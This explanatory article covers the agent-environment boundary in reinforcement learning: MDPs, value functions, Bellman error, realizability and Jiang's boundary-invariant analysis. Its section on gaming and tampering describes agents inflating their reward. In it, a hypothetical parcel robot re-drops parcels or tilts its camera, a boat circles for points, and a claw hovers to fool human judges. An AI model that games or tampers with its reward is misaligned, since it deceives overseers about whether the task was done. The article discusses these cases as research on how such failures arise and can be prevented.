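# Embedded agents and the boundary between agent and environment in reinforcement learning

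## The standard picture of an agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward, a number that scores how well things are going. Engineers use it to teach robots to grasp objects, to build game-playing programs and to improve language models at mathematics and coding. The theory divides the world into the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which is everything else. The line between them is called the agent-environment boundary. The agent sends actions across it to the environment and receives observations and rewards in return.

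A physical robot has no built-in line between agent and environment. Its control program runs on a computer in the same room as the objects it handles, and a fire could destroy them all. The device that produces the reward is in that room too. Engineers can usually ignore this, and the two-part picture has worked well for them. Research on embedded agents concerns the cases where they cannot ignore it.

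For example, a robot arm in a warehouse might move parcels from a belt into a bin. A camera hangs over the bin, and a program uses its pictures to count the parcels, giving one point of reward for each parcel that enters the bin. An untrained arm is slow and breaks things, so the engineers train it first in a simulator, a program that imitates the belt, the arm and the camera, and then on the real belt.

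### The loop and its mathematics

Time runs in steps, $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ At each step the agent receives the state $S_t$, a description of the situation (belt clear, arm empty), and picks an action $A_t$. One step later the environment returns a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards, a discount factor and the transition probabilities

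$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1} = s' \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\},$$

which give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These chances depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. That condition, the Markov property, is really a demand on the description of the state, which has to hold everything about the past that matters for the future. If a jam two minutes ago makes another jam more likely now, the state must record it.

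Often the agent receives only an observation $O_t$ that leaves out part of the state. In a camera picture, for example, one parcel may hide another. The latest observation may then not contain enough information to choose the best action, and a good agent has to act on the whole history of its observations and actions.

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting, with $\pi(a \mid s)$ the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the return, the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

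$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters. A steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted sum of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

A value function gives the return that one can expect from a policy. The expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

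$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s],$$

and the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on is

$$q_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a].$$

The optimal value functions, $v_*(s) = \max_\pi v_\pi(s)$ and $q_*(s,a) = \max_\pi q_\pi(s,a)$, give the most that any policy can achieve. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_*(s') \Big],$$

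where $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. In words, a state is worth the reward from the best action available there plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads. An agent that has $q_*$ needs no further planning, because the action with the highest $q_*$ is always a best one.

Suppose the parcel arm can work carefully, at one parcel per step, or fast, at two parcels in a single step followed by a jam that takes two steps to clear. With $\gamma = 0.9$, working carefully forever has value 10, while working fast forever has value $v = 2 + 0.9^3 v$, or about 7.4. Careful work is therefore the optimal policy, $v_*$ of a clear belt is 10, and $q_*$ of one fast run followed by careful work is $2 + 0.9^3 \times 10$, or about 9.3. If the engineers set $\gamma$ below about 0.62, fast work becomes optimal, even though the belt and the arm have not changed.

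### What counts as the agent

The field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, treats whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. The boundary therefore marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know every transition probability of its environment and still face a hard problem, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

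Under this rule, the agent is smaller than most people would make it. The parcel robot's motors belong to the environment because the program can send a motor a voltage but cannot guarantee that the arm moves, since a gear may slip. The robot's joints and camera also belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles and sense organs. The agent is only the part that turns states into actions. The computation of reward is outside the agent too, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot's casing. Sutton and Barto place it there because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to set it at will.

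That "must" is a condition on the model and does not physically protect the camera. The camera is part of the environment, which the agent's actions affect, so a robot with an arm long enough to reach the camera can push it. Pushing the camera does not give the robot arbitrary control over it, so the boundary stays where it was, but the robot can now influence its reward.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, list other assumptions of an MDP. Time is divided into steps, each with a well-defined state and action; the agent chooses its actions freely; the next state depends only on the current state and action; and the transition probabilities do not change over time. They think these assumptions fit ordinary intuitions about agents and the universe reasonably well, since the time steps can be very fine and the state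 can be that of the entire physical universe. They do question the assumption that an agent which maximises the reward it receives will complete the task.

A separated agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions, observations and rewards. In an MDP the policy is not part of the state, so no transition can read, alter or delete it. An embedded agent is made of parts of its environment, so the environment can read, alter or delete its policy. The parcel robot's policy, for example, is a file on a disk. A technician can copy the file, an overheating processor can corrupt it, and a heavy parcel dropped on the power cable can stop the program that reads it. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the resulting theoretical problems, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add that an embedded agent is smaller than its environment and so cannot hold a complete and accurate model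 of it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalises this limit by treating the agent as an automaton simulated by the environment's dynamics. The size of the automaton's internal state space restricts the behaviours it can produce.

### From the task to the number the learner receives

The parcel robot has three rewards, where a plain MDP has only one. The true reward measures what the designers want, for example one point for each undamaged parcel that ends up in the right bin. The implemented reward is what the camera and the counting program compute as a stand-in for the true reward. The observed reward is the number that reaches the learning algorithm after passing through a cable and a computer's memory.

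| What happens | True reward | Implemented reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm puts a new parcel in the right bin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The arm does the same, but the parcel is too small for the camera to register | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The arm does the same, but a loose cable loses the signal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The arm lifts a parcel out of the bin and drops it back in | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The arm has tilted the camera towards another belt, and a parcel passes there | 0 | 1 | 1 |

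Everitt and colleagues represent the difference with a parameter. They write the true reward, which they call the intended reward, as $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$ and the observed reward as $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ is the reward program running at time $t$. The subscript allows the program to change during a run. If the program works from a camera, its input is an observation $O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, and the camera's setting $\Theta^O_t$ can change too. Standard formulations don't allow for these changes. They assume what Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call secure feedback in *REALab*, meaning that the observed reward always matches the true one, so they don't distinguish reward as an evaluation of the agent from reward as feedback for its learning.

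Written side by side, what the designers want and what the training does are

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^{\text{true}}_t\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^{\text{observed}}_t\Big].$$

Training can depart from the task in three places. The first is the simulator, which replaces the real transition probabilities $p$ with $\hat p$. Simulated cartons, for example, may never sag or stick together. The second is the approximation, since the implemented reward counts arrivals and ignores labels and dents. The third is the channel, the physical route from the bin to the learner, which can fail by accident and which the robot may be able to disturb. The channel is harmless while the robot trains in a simulator that takes the count from its own internal tally, because there is no camera to push. Everitt and colleagues observe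 that tampering becomes possible when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward, which for the parcel robot happens once it works on the real belt.

Researchers commonly compute reward from camera images. The grasping robot in *QT-Opt* (2018) took one picture of the scene after each attempted grasp, with the arm out of view, and another after trying to drop the object into the bin. If the two pictures differed by more than a threshold, the robot received a reward of 1. The policy learned well, succeeding 96 per cent of the time, even though this test could miss small objects. When the researchers reviewed 28 recorded failures, they found that 3 had been good grasps. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a robot to hand over an object with a reward from an image classifier that used a single side camera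 and was 99 per cent accurate. The training took 43,000 steps, or a little over an hour at ten steps a second.

Those error rates are low, but they are probably the wrong measure, because training can raise them. Errors that occur more or less at random, such as the missed small objects, slow learning somewhat. But if the arm can reliably trigger an error that earns it reward, training will tend to make that error more frequent.

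### Gaming and tampering

Reward gaming means scoring high on the implemented reward and low on the true reward without changing the process that computes the reward. The parcel robot games its reward when it shows the camera the same parcel twice. Reward tampering means changing the process that computes the reward, the inputs to that process, or the channel that carries the reward. The parcel robot tampers when it moves the camera. The numbers in the last two rows of the table are identical, so nobody could distinguish gaming from tampering using the rewards alone.

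*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes gaming from tampering because they may need different fixes. A more accurate reward function can in principle end gaming. Tampering bypasses or alters even an accurate reward function, so preventing it may require more robust software and hardware.

Suppose that dropping an old parcel back in takes the parcel robot half as long as fetching a new one, so that the counter registers two arrivals per step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this trick is worth 20 in observed reward, compared with 10 for careful sorting, but its true value is zero. The engineers then make the program read labels so that it counts each parcel only once. But suppose the arm can also tilt the camera towards the main belt, where five new parcels pass at every step. Tilting takes ten steps, during which the robot earns no reward, so it is worth $0.9^{10} \times 5/(1-0.9)$,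 or about 17.4. Reading labels doesn't prevent this, because every passing parcel really is new. The repair has therefore ended the gaming but made tampering the best policy available. A camera mount beyond the arm's reach would have prevented the tampering. A learner might not find this policy, however, because it has no data on what a tilt would earn if its arm has never bumped the camera.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects real cases, some of them very similar to the parcel shown twice. In combat tasks built on the video game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units and their shields. When one type of enemy had shields that grew back, the agents learned to let the shields recover and shoot them down again instead of finishing the enemy. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded with the game's score abandoned the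 race and circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and rammed others, but it still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the boat would have circled endlessly if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon. They conclude that one cannot judge a reward function without its environment, and they consider the line between a flawed reward and a flawed environment fuzzy.

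Some cases are hard to classify as gaming or tampering. In another experiment, people watched video clips of a robot claw and judged which clip came closer to a successful grasp. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. This suggests gaming, because the claw touched neither the camera nor the judges, but it also resembles tampering, because the claw made the judges' input, the video, misleading. Everitt and colleagues would ask whether the agent had changed the relation between the task-relevant facts and the reward function's input beyond the range the designers intended. A robot can change that relation harmlessly by turning its head, but it goes too far if it holds a photograph in front of the lens, even though the camera still accurately records what is in front of it.

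The test depends on what the designers intended, which a standard MDP does not record. Everitt and colleagues accept that tampering with a reward function cannot be identified in a standard MDP, and they also classify tampering that feeds the function false inputs as a type of gaming. Kumar and colleagues concede that tampering is hard to define precisely, even when intuitions about particular cases are clear. In the claw example, the researchers left the camera in place and added visual cues to help the judges see depth, a fix suited to gaming.

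## What changes when the boundary is moved

Some programs that learn to play Atari video games shrink each picture of the screen before passing it to a neural network. This step stays fixed during learning. A designer can count it as part of the environment, which makes the small picture the state, or as part of the agent, which makes the full screen the state. The program runs identically either way, and the network receives the same small pictures and rewards. Nan Jiang (2019) showed in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that the optimal value function nevertheless differs between the two choices, as do the guarantees that theorists prove with it.

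Suppose the ball in the game is so small that it vanishes when the program shrinks the picture. A screen with the ball heading for the paddle and a screen with the ball heading past it then produce the same small picture. Suppose also that the best play is worth 10 from one screen and 2 from the other. If the full screen is the state, $q_*$ takes both values. If the small picture is the state, $q_*$ has a single value there, which is 6 if the two screens are equally common and the same play is best after both. A network that receives only the small picture gets the same input from both screens, so it can represent 6 but not both 10 and 2. Whether it can represent the optimal value function depends on whether we call the full screen or the small picture the state, even though that choice doesn't change the network.

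Authors sometimes make this decision explicitly. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) counts an agent's camera as part of the environment, although the designer chooses the camera. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) defines value functions on the whole history of actions and observations instead of on the environment's state. This helps when shrinking the picture destroys the Markov property, because the history contains everything the agent has received.

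### One bandit, two guarantees

Jiang's simplest example is a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which the agent receives a context, picks an action and collects a reward. Two contexts occur equally often, and one gives a reward of 1 while the other gives 0. There is only one action, so every policy is optimal and earns 0.5 on average. The learner has only one candidate value function, $f$, which equals 0.5 in both contexts.

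The standard guarantee for learning by regression in such a problem is

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{approx}} = \min_{f \in \mathcal F} \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f - q_*)^2\big].$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy from the start, $J_*$ is the best achievable return, and $\hat\pi$ is the greedy policy, which picks the action the learned function rates highest. $\mathcal F$ is the set of candidate functions and $\mu$ is the distribution of the data. The number $C$ measures how well the data cover the situations that the candidate policies lead to, and it is 1 in this bandit. The regression error $\epsilon$ is 0 because there is only one candidate function.

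If the context counts as the state, $q_*$ is 1 in one context and 0 in the other. The candidate is off by 0.5 in each, so $\epsilon_{\text{approx}} = 0.25$ and the guarantee is $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$. If the designer leaves the context out of the state, the reward is a coin flip with mean 0.5, so the candidate equals $q_*$ exactly and the guarantee is 0.5. Both guarantees are correct, but $-0.5$ is useless because no policy can earn less than 0 in this problem. The bandit, the data and the learner are the same in both calculations.

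Jiang removes the discrepancy by asking less of the candidate. It no longer has to be right in each context, only on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[f^*] = \mathbb{E}_\nu[r] \quad \text{for every distribution } \nu \text{ that the candidate policies can produce.}$$

The constant 0.5 passes this test wherever the boundary lies. The guarantee becomes $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi_{f^*}) - 2\sqrt{C\epsilon}$, where $\pi_{f^*}$ is the greedy policy of $f^*$, and it equals 0.5 in the bandit.

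However, a correct average does not guarantee that regression will select $f^*$. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in both contexts, and the learner can choose between a function with the values 1 and 0 and a function that equals 0.6 in both. The first function has the correct average, but regression selects the second because its mean squared error is 0.01 rather than 0.25. Jiang therefore adds a condition on the squared errors: any other candidate's error must exceed that of $f^*$ by exactly the mean squared distance between the two functions. This condition rules out the example and ensures that regression with enough data finds $f^*$.

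### What depends on the boundary

Several other quantities change along with $q_*$. One is the Bellman operator $T$, which turns a function $f$ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

$$(Tf)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} f(s',a').$$

The Bellman error is the difference $f - Tf$. It is zero everywhere only for $q_*$, and many learning algorithms are designed to make it small. In a bandit there is no next state, so $Tf$ is the expected reward.

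| Quantity in the original bandit, with $f = 0.5$ | Context is part of the state | Context is not part of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value of the action | 1 or 0 | 0.5 |
| Bellman operator applied to $f$ | 1 or 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared Bellman error of $f$ | 0.25 | 0 |
| Expected return of the only policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A fixed policy's values from particular states, $v_\pi$ and $q_\pi$, depend on the boundary, but its expected return from the start does not. An engineer can estimate that expected return by running the policy $n$ times and averaging the returns, without defining the state. The estimate's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, however many states there are.

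The optimal policy can change as well, and with it the best achievable return. The bandit has only one action, so its optimal policy can't change. Jiang gives another example, in which an episode ends with a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Earlier actions determine $p$, which is at least 0.5. The final draw can be replaced with a hidden state, which is A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. In A, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and action $b$ gives 0, and in B the rewards are reversed. A learner that can't tell A from B does best to choose $a$, which earns $p$ on average, as before. If its earlier actions can make $p$ either 0.6 or 0.9, it should choose the actions that make $p$ 0.9. An optimal policy that depends on the hidden state earns 1 whether $p$ is 0.6 or 0.9.

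This matters for imitation learning, in which a program learns from an expert's demonstrations. An expert that is optimal for the richer state may act arbitrarily until the last step, in which case the learner learns nothing from its demonstrations about raising $p$. Jiang finds that the demonstrations remain useless even if the learner weights them by their returns.

### Why data cannot reveal the Bellman error

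The obvious way to estimate the squared Bellman error is to compare $f(s,a)$ with the reward and next state that actually followed, then square the difference and average. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, an overview of learning from previously collected data, break down what this average measures:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s,a) - y)^2\big]}_{\text{observable}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f - Tf)^2\big]}_{\text{Bellman error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(Tf - y)^2\big]}_{\text{noise}}, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} f(s',a').$$

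The decomposition is stated for a fixed policy, but it works the same way with the maximum. In the bandit, the observable part is 0.25, which is all Bellman error if the state includes the context and all noise if it doesn't. Moving the boundary therefore shifts the entire amount from one term to the other, and no amount of data can determine how to divide it.

Ordinary regression also has a noise term, but it is the same for every candidate function, so minimising the total still finds the best one. In reinforcement learning, the target $y$ contains $f$ itself, so the noise term varies with the candidate, and minimising the total can favour the wrong function.

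Sutton and Barto's textbook proves the point with two small processes. In the first, state A leads to state B with reward 0. From B, the process either stays in B with reward $-1$ or returns to A with reward 1, with equal probability. The second process adds a state, B′, that the learner cannot distinguish from B. Here A leads to B or B′ with equal probability and reward 0, B always returns to A with reward 1, and B′ leads to B or B′ with equal probability and reward $-1$. Both processes give the learner data with the same statistics, but the value function that is zero everywhere has a mean squared Bellman error of 0 in the first process and 2/3 in the second.

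The function that minimises the error also differs. It gives A the value 0 without B′, and about $-0.5$ with B′ when $\gamma$ is close to 1. This is worse than with the value error, which is the distance between an estimate and the true values. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) note in *Commit to the Bit* that the value error cannot be learned from data either, but its minimiser is the same for all environments that produce the same data.

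Jiang considers the textbook's result obvious once one sees that Bellman errors depend on the boundary, since ordinary data do not record where a theorist drew it. Sampling a second next state from the same state would separate error from noise, but this requires resetting the environment, and choosing what to reset means choosing a boundary.

Jiang does not dismiss methods based on the Bellman error. A single function has no well-defined Bellman error, but it may have one relative to a suitable class of functions. One method that Jiang and Xie describe estimates the noise as the smallest squared error that any function in a helper class achieves, and subtracts it from the observable total. The choice of helper class in effect sets the boundary. In the bandit, a helper class of constants gives a noise of 0.25 and a Bellman error of 0, whereas one that can tell the contexts apart gives a noise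 of 0 and a Bellman error of 0.25.

The plain average of the Bellman error, without squaring, is easier to handle. Jiang and Xie show that for a fixed policy $\pi$ and its own Bellman operator $T^\pi$,

$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[f - T^\pi f\big],$$

where $J_f(\pi)$ is the return that $f$ predicts and $d^\pi$ is the discounted distribution of the states and actions that the policy visits. In the bandit the errors of $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ cancel, and the average is 0 under both boundaries. This is as it should be, because $f$ predicts the return correctly.

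Even if a learner could measure the squared Bellman error, *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that a lower Bellman error does not guarantee more accurate values. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an estimate that is 10 too high in every state has a Bellman error of only $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$, because the mistake in each state nearly cancels the mistake in the next. An estimate that is alternately 1 too high and 1 too low along a loop of two states is ten times as accurate, but has a larger Bellman error of $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$.

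### Realizability

Realizability is the assumption that the function a learner is looking for is in its set of candidates, $\mathcal F$. For value functions this usually means $q_* \in \mathcal F$, so whether it holds can depend on where the boundary is drawn, because $q_*$ does. If 0.5 is the only candidate, realizability holds in the bandit without contexts but not in the bandit with them.

Jiang also proves that no algorithm can reliably check realizability from ordinary data. The proof uses a regression problem with a single candidate function, the constant 1/2, and a very large number of contexts. In one world, each observation is a fresh coin flip, 0 or 1, and the candidate is exactly right. In the other, each context has a fixed result, set in advance by a single coin flip. The correct function then takes only the values 0 and 1, and the candidate's mean squared error is 1/4. A learner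 can distinguish these worlds only if some context turns up twice. With 1,000 observations and a billion equally likely contexts, the chance of any repetition is about 1 in 2,000, and adding more contexts can make it arbitrarily small.

Realizability is not sufficient for learning either. Fitted Q-Iteration is a standard algorithm that learns a value function through a series of regressions, each using the previous estimate to compute its targets. Jiang and Xie cite a result showing that the version for evaluating a fixed policy can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a one-parameter function class that contains the true value function.

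An example with two states shows how. One state leads to the other, which leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. The true values are therefore zero. The candidates assign the value $w$ to the first state and $2w$ to the second, so $w = 0$ is exactly right. The regression targets in both states are $\gamma \cdot 2w_k$, where $w_k$ is the current parameter. If the data contain both states equally often, the best fit is

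$$w_{k+1} = \tfrac{6}{5}\gamma\, w_k.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the parameter grows by 8 per cent each round, so it moves away from the true value unless it starts at zero.

Applying the Bellman operator to a candidate gives a function with the same value in both states, and the only candidate with that property is zero. Theorists usually rule this problem out by assuming Bellman completeness, which requires that $Tf \in \mathcal F$ whenever $f \in \mathcal F$. This requirement is awkward because adding candidates can break it. In this example, the class containing only the zero function is complete, but the larger class of all multiples $w$ is not. In ordinary regression, enlarging the class never makes the best approximation to the target worse.

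The assumptions needed besides realizability depend on the data. When Bellman completeness holds, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two combinations of assumptions that suffice for finding a good policy with a manageable number of samples. Either the class contains the value functions of all policies and the data cover one good policy, or the class contains a single value function and the data cover all policies. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) measures violations of completeness by a number $\beta$, which is 0 for a complete class. Earlier analyses predicted an error that no amount of data would remove, but in the new analysis, violations with $\beta$ below 1 only slow learning, by a factor of about 3 in one of the paper's illustrations. These conditions refer to the Bellman operator, so they still depend on the boundary.

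### Fitted Q-Iteration without a chosen boundary

Jiang extends the repair for the bandit to problems with many steps by analysing Fitted Q-Iteration with conditions that do not mention the values of individual states. The data consist of independent samples $(s,a,r,s')$, with $(s,a)$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$. In each round the algorithm picks the candidate that minimises the loss

$$\mathcal L_\mu(f; f_{i-1}) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} f_{i-1}(s',a')\big)^2\Big],$$

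or rather its average over a finite dataset. After $k$ rounds it returns the greedy policy of the latest function.

The standard analysis assumes Bellman completeness and good coverage. Good coverage means that $\nu(s,a)/\mu(s,a) \le C$ for every state and action and every admissible distribution $\nu$, roughly a distribution that policies built from the candidates can produce at some time step. Jiang replaces this with

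$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(f - f')^2\big] \le C\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f - f')^2\big] \quad \text{for all } f, f' \in \mathcal F.$$

The new condition compares only candidate functions. Suppose the Atari player's training data never include a certain background colour, and the shrinking step removes colour. If the full screen is the state, the ratio $\nu/\mu$ is infinite for screens with the missing colour. But no candidate depends on colour, so the gap in the data does not affect the new condition.

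In place of completeness, Jiang assumes that for every candidate $f$ there is a candidate $g$ with the right averages,

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[g] = \mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} f(s',a')\Big] \quad \text{for every admissible } \nu,$$

and that the loss of any other candidate $f'$ exceeds that of $g$ by exactly their squared distance,

$$\mathcal L_\mu(f'; f) - \mathcal L_\mu(g; f) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f' - g)^2\big].$$

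These are the two conditions from the bandit case, with $r + \gamma \max_{a'} f(s',a')$ as the reward. The operator $B$ that maps $f$ to $g$ replaces the Bellman operator.

In the standard theory, $q_*$ exists because the Bellman operator is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two functions reduces the distance between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. Jiang proves a similar property for $B$. The distance between $Bf$ and $Bf'$ under an admissible distribution is at most $\gamma$ times the distance between $f$ and $f'$ under a distribution one step later, which is also admissible. Applying $B$ repeatedly therefore leads to a replacement for $q_*$, a candidate $f^*$ whose distance from $Bf^*$ is zero under every admissible distribution.

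The published proof has a gap at this step. It applies the condition on losses under every admissible distribution, although the assumption covers only the data distribution $\mu$. The argument works if one assumes the condition for the admissible distributions as well.

The final guarantee is

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{f^*}) - \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\sqrt{C\epsilon}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k V_{\max}\right),$$

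where $\epsilon$ bounds the excess loss in each round and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. Each regression adds an error of up to $\sqrt{C\epsilon}$. Later rounds shrink it by $\gamma$ each time, so the errors sum to at most $\sqrt{C\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)$. The term $\gamma^k V_{\max}$ is what remains of the arbitrary starting function, and the factor in front converts errors in values into lost return.

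The guarantee is demanding in practice. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1 and perfect coverage ($C = 1$), $V_{\max}$ is 10, and running 57 rounds with $\sqrt\epsilon$ below 0.0025 would be enough to guarantee a loss of at most 1. Standard bounds of this kind are just as strict. The advantage of this one is that it compares the learned policy with $\pi_{f^*}$, the greedy policy of one of the learner's own candidates, rather than with the optimal policy for a state that the learner may never receive.

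### When random numbers are part of the state

At the extreme, a designer can include the source of randomness in the state. Any random transition can be written as a deterministic function with an extra random input, $s' = T(s, a, \sigma)$. If the environment draws all the values of $\sigma$ at the start of an episode and stores them in the state, every later transition is deterministic. In a computer game, the state of the random number generator serves as $\sigma$. Jiang calls this choice "boundary 0".

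Suppose a robot can grip a parcel in two ways, each of which holds with probability one half, independently of the other. If the robot can't observe the random draws that determine which grips will hold, its best policy succeeds half the time. At boundary 0, the optimal policy for the same task depends on the draws. It picks a grip that will hold whenever there is one, so it succeeds three quarters of the time, but it needs information that no real robot has.

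When transitions have no noise, a learner can minimise the observable squared error directly and reach $q_*$ without any risk of divergence. Every problem is deterministic at boundary 0, but Jiang argues against always using this method because the learner would be trying to learn the $q_*$ of boundary 0. A learner without access to $\sigma$ cannot represent that function, so realizability fails badly.

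In a simple example, a parcel slides at random, with equal probability, onto a good chute, which always pays 1, or a bad chute, which always pays 0. Without discounting, the correct values are 0.5 before the slide, 1 on the good chute and 0 on the bad one. Minimising the squared error instead gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. The method pulls the chutes' values away from the correct ones and towards the value before the slide, because it counts the random change in value during the slide as a prediction error.

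Boundary 0 also shows why the admissible distributions must include every way an episode can start. If the agent could begin from a single chosen state that includes $\sigma$, it would get the same random outcomes every time, and its data would misrepresent their probabilities. However, Jiang's proof does not require the training data to come from an admissible distribution. Jiang has no intuitive explanation for this, and suggests only that the coverage condition rules out the troublesome cases.

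### Limits and later theory

Boundary-dependent analysis makes stronger assumptions, which make the mathematics easier, and Jiang does not recommend abandoning it. Jiang wrote the paper to show that an invariant analysis is possible and to ground discussion of the conceptual issues in concrete mathematics, because such discussion can easily become vacuous. Jiang's own work with Xie uses a fixed state space and the ordinary Bellman operator.

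The invariant conditions are also only partly testable. Each is a statement about averages, so an engineer can collect data to check it for particular functions and a particular distribution. But the conditions must hold for all candidate functions and all admissible distributions, and checking every combination would take a great deal of effort. Jiang suggests testing a varied selection of combinations and leaves the design of such tests to future work.

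Other researchers have changed the definition of the Bellman error so that data can determine it. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) does this by using only functions of the learner's inputs to test for errors. Eberhard and colleagues compare the estimate with the average outcome given the learner's observation $z$, instead of the outcome given the hidden state. They call the result the Bellman risk:

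$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(v(z_t) - \mathbb{E}[\,r_{t+1} + v(z_{t+1}) \mid z_t\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

In Jiang's terms, this puts the boundary where the learner's observations arrive.

The main example is a corridor of $k$ cells that all look the same, so the learner has to give them a single value. From the starting cell, the agent can leave on the left for a reward of 1, or walk right through the corridor, losing 1 for each cell it enters and gaining $k$ at the far end. Walking right earns 0 in total, so leaving on the left is better, but the agent will go right if the corridor's value exceeds 2. For a policy that always walks right through ten cells, minimising the value error gives the corridor a value of 5.5, and minimising the Bellman error gives it 10. Minimising the Bellman risk gives it 1, the true value of the first cell, so the agent correctly leaves on the left.

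Eberhard and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea by changing one line of Q-learning, a classic method for estimating $q_*$, so that the agent repeats its chosen action until its observation changes. They tested it on corridors where the left exit carries a penalty of 1 and walking right is best. Ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors, while the new version quickly found the best policy.

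They also prove that the algorithm finds the best policy without memory under a condition strictly weaker than the realizability of $q_*$. Suppose we change which hidden state the agent lands in when its observation changes, using only entrances that already exist. The algorithm succeeds if the best policy for every such rearrangement is also best in the original environment. The corridor meets this condition even though its cells have different optimal values. But the condition still concerns hidden states, so it depends on where the boundary is drawn, unlike Jiang's averages. Some assumption is probably unavoidable, because finding the best memoryless policy is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

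## Whether there is one correct place for the boundary

Jiang proved that moving the boundary changes $q_*$ and some guarantees, but this does not settle whether one position is right. An agreed definition of an agent could settle the question, but reinforcement learning has none. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no such model of an agent. Q-learning, for example, is a method that an agent might use and does not describe what agents have in common.

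"Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" calls this neglect of the agent the "environment spotlight" and counts it as one of three dogmas. The second is treating learning as the search for a solution, after which learning can stop. The third is the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising expected cumulative reward can express every goal. The paper recommends dropping the first two and keeping the third with reservations. A reward function can express someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, so it excludes anyone who considers happiness and justice incomparable.

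Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argued in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that an observer makes about the system.

### Four conditions for agency

Abel and colleagues define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. An agent must be an individual with a boundary around it, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that judging each of these four conditions requires a choice that the system itself does not settle, so whether a system counts as an agent depends on all of those choices.

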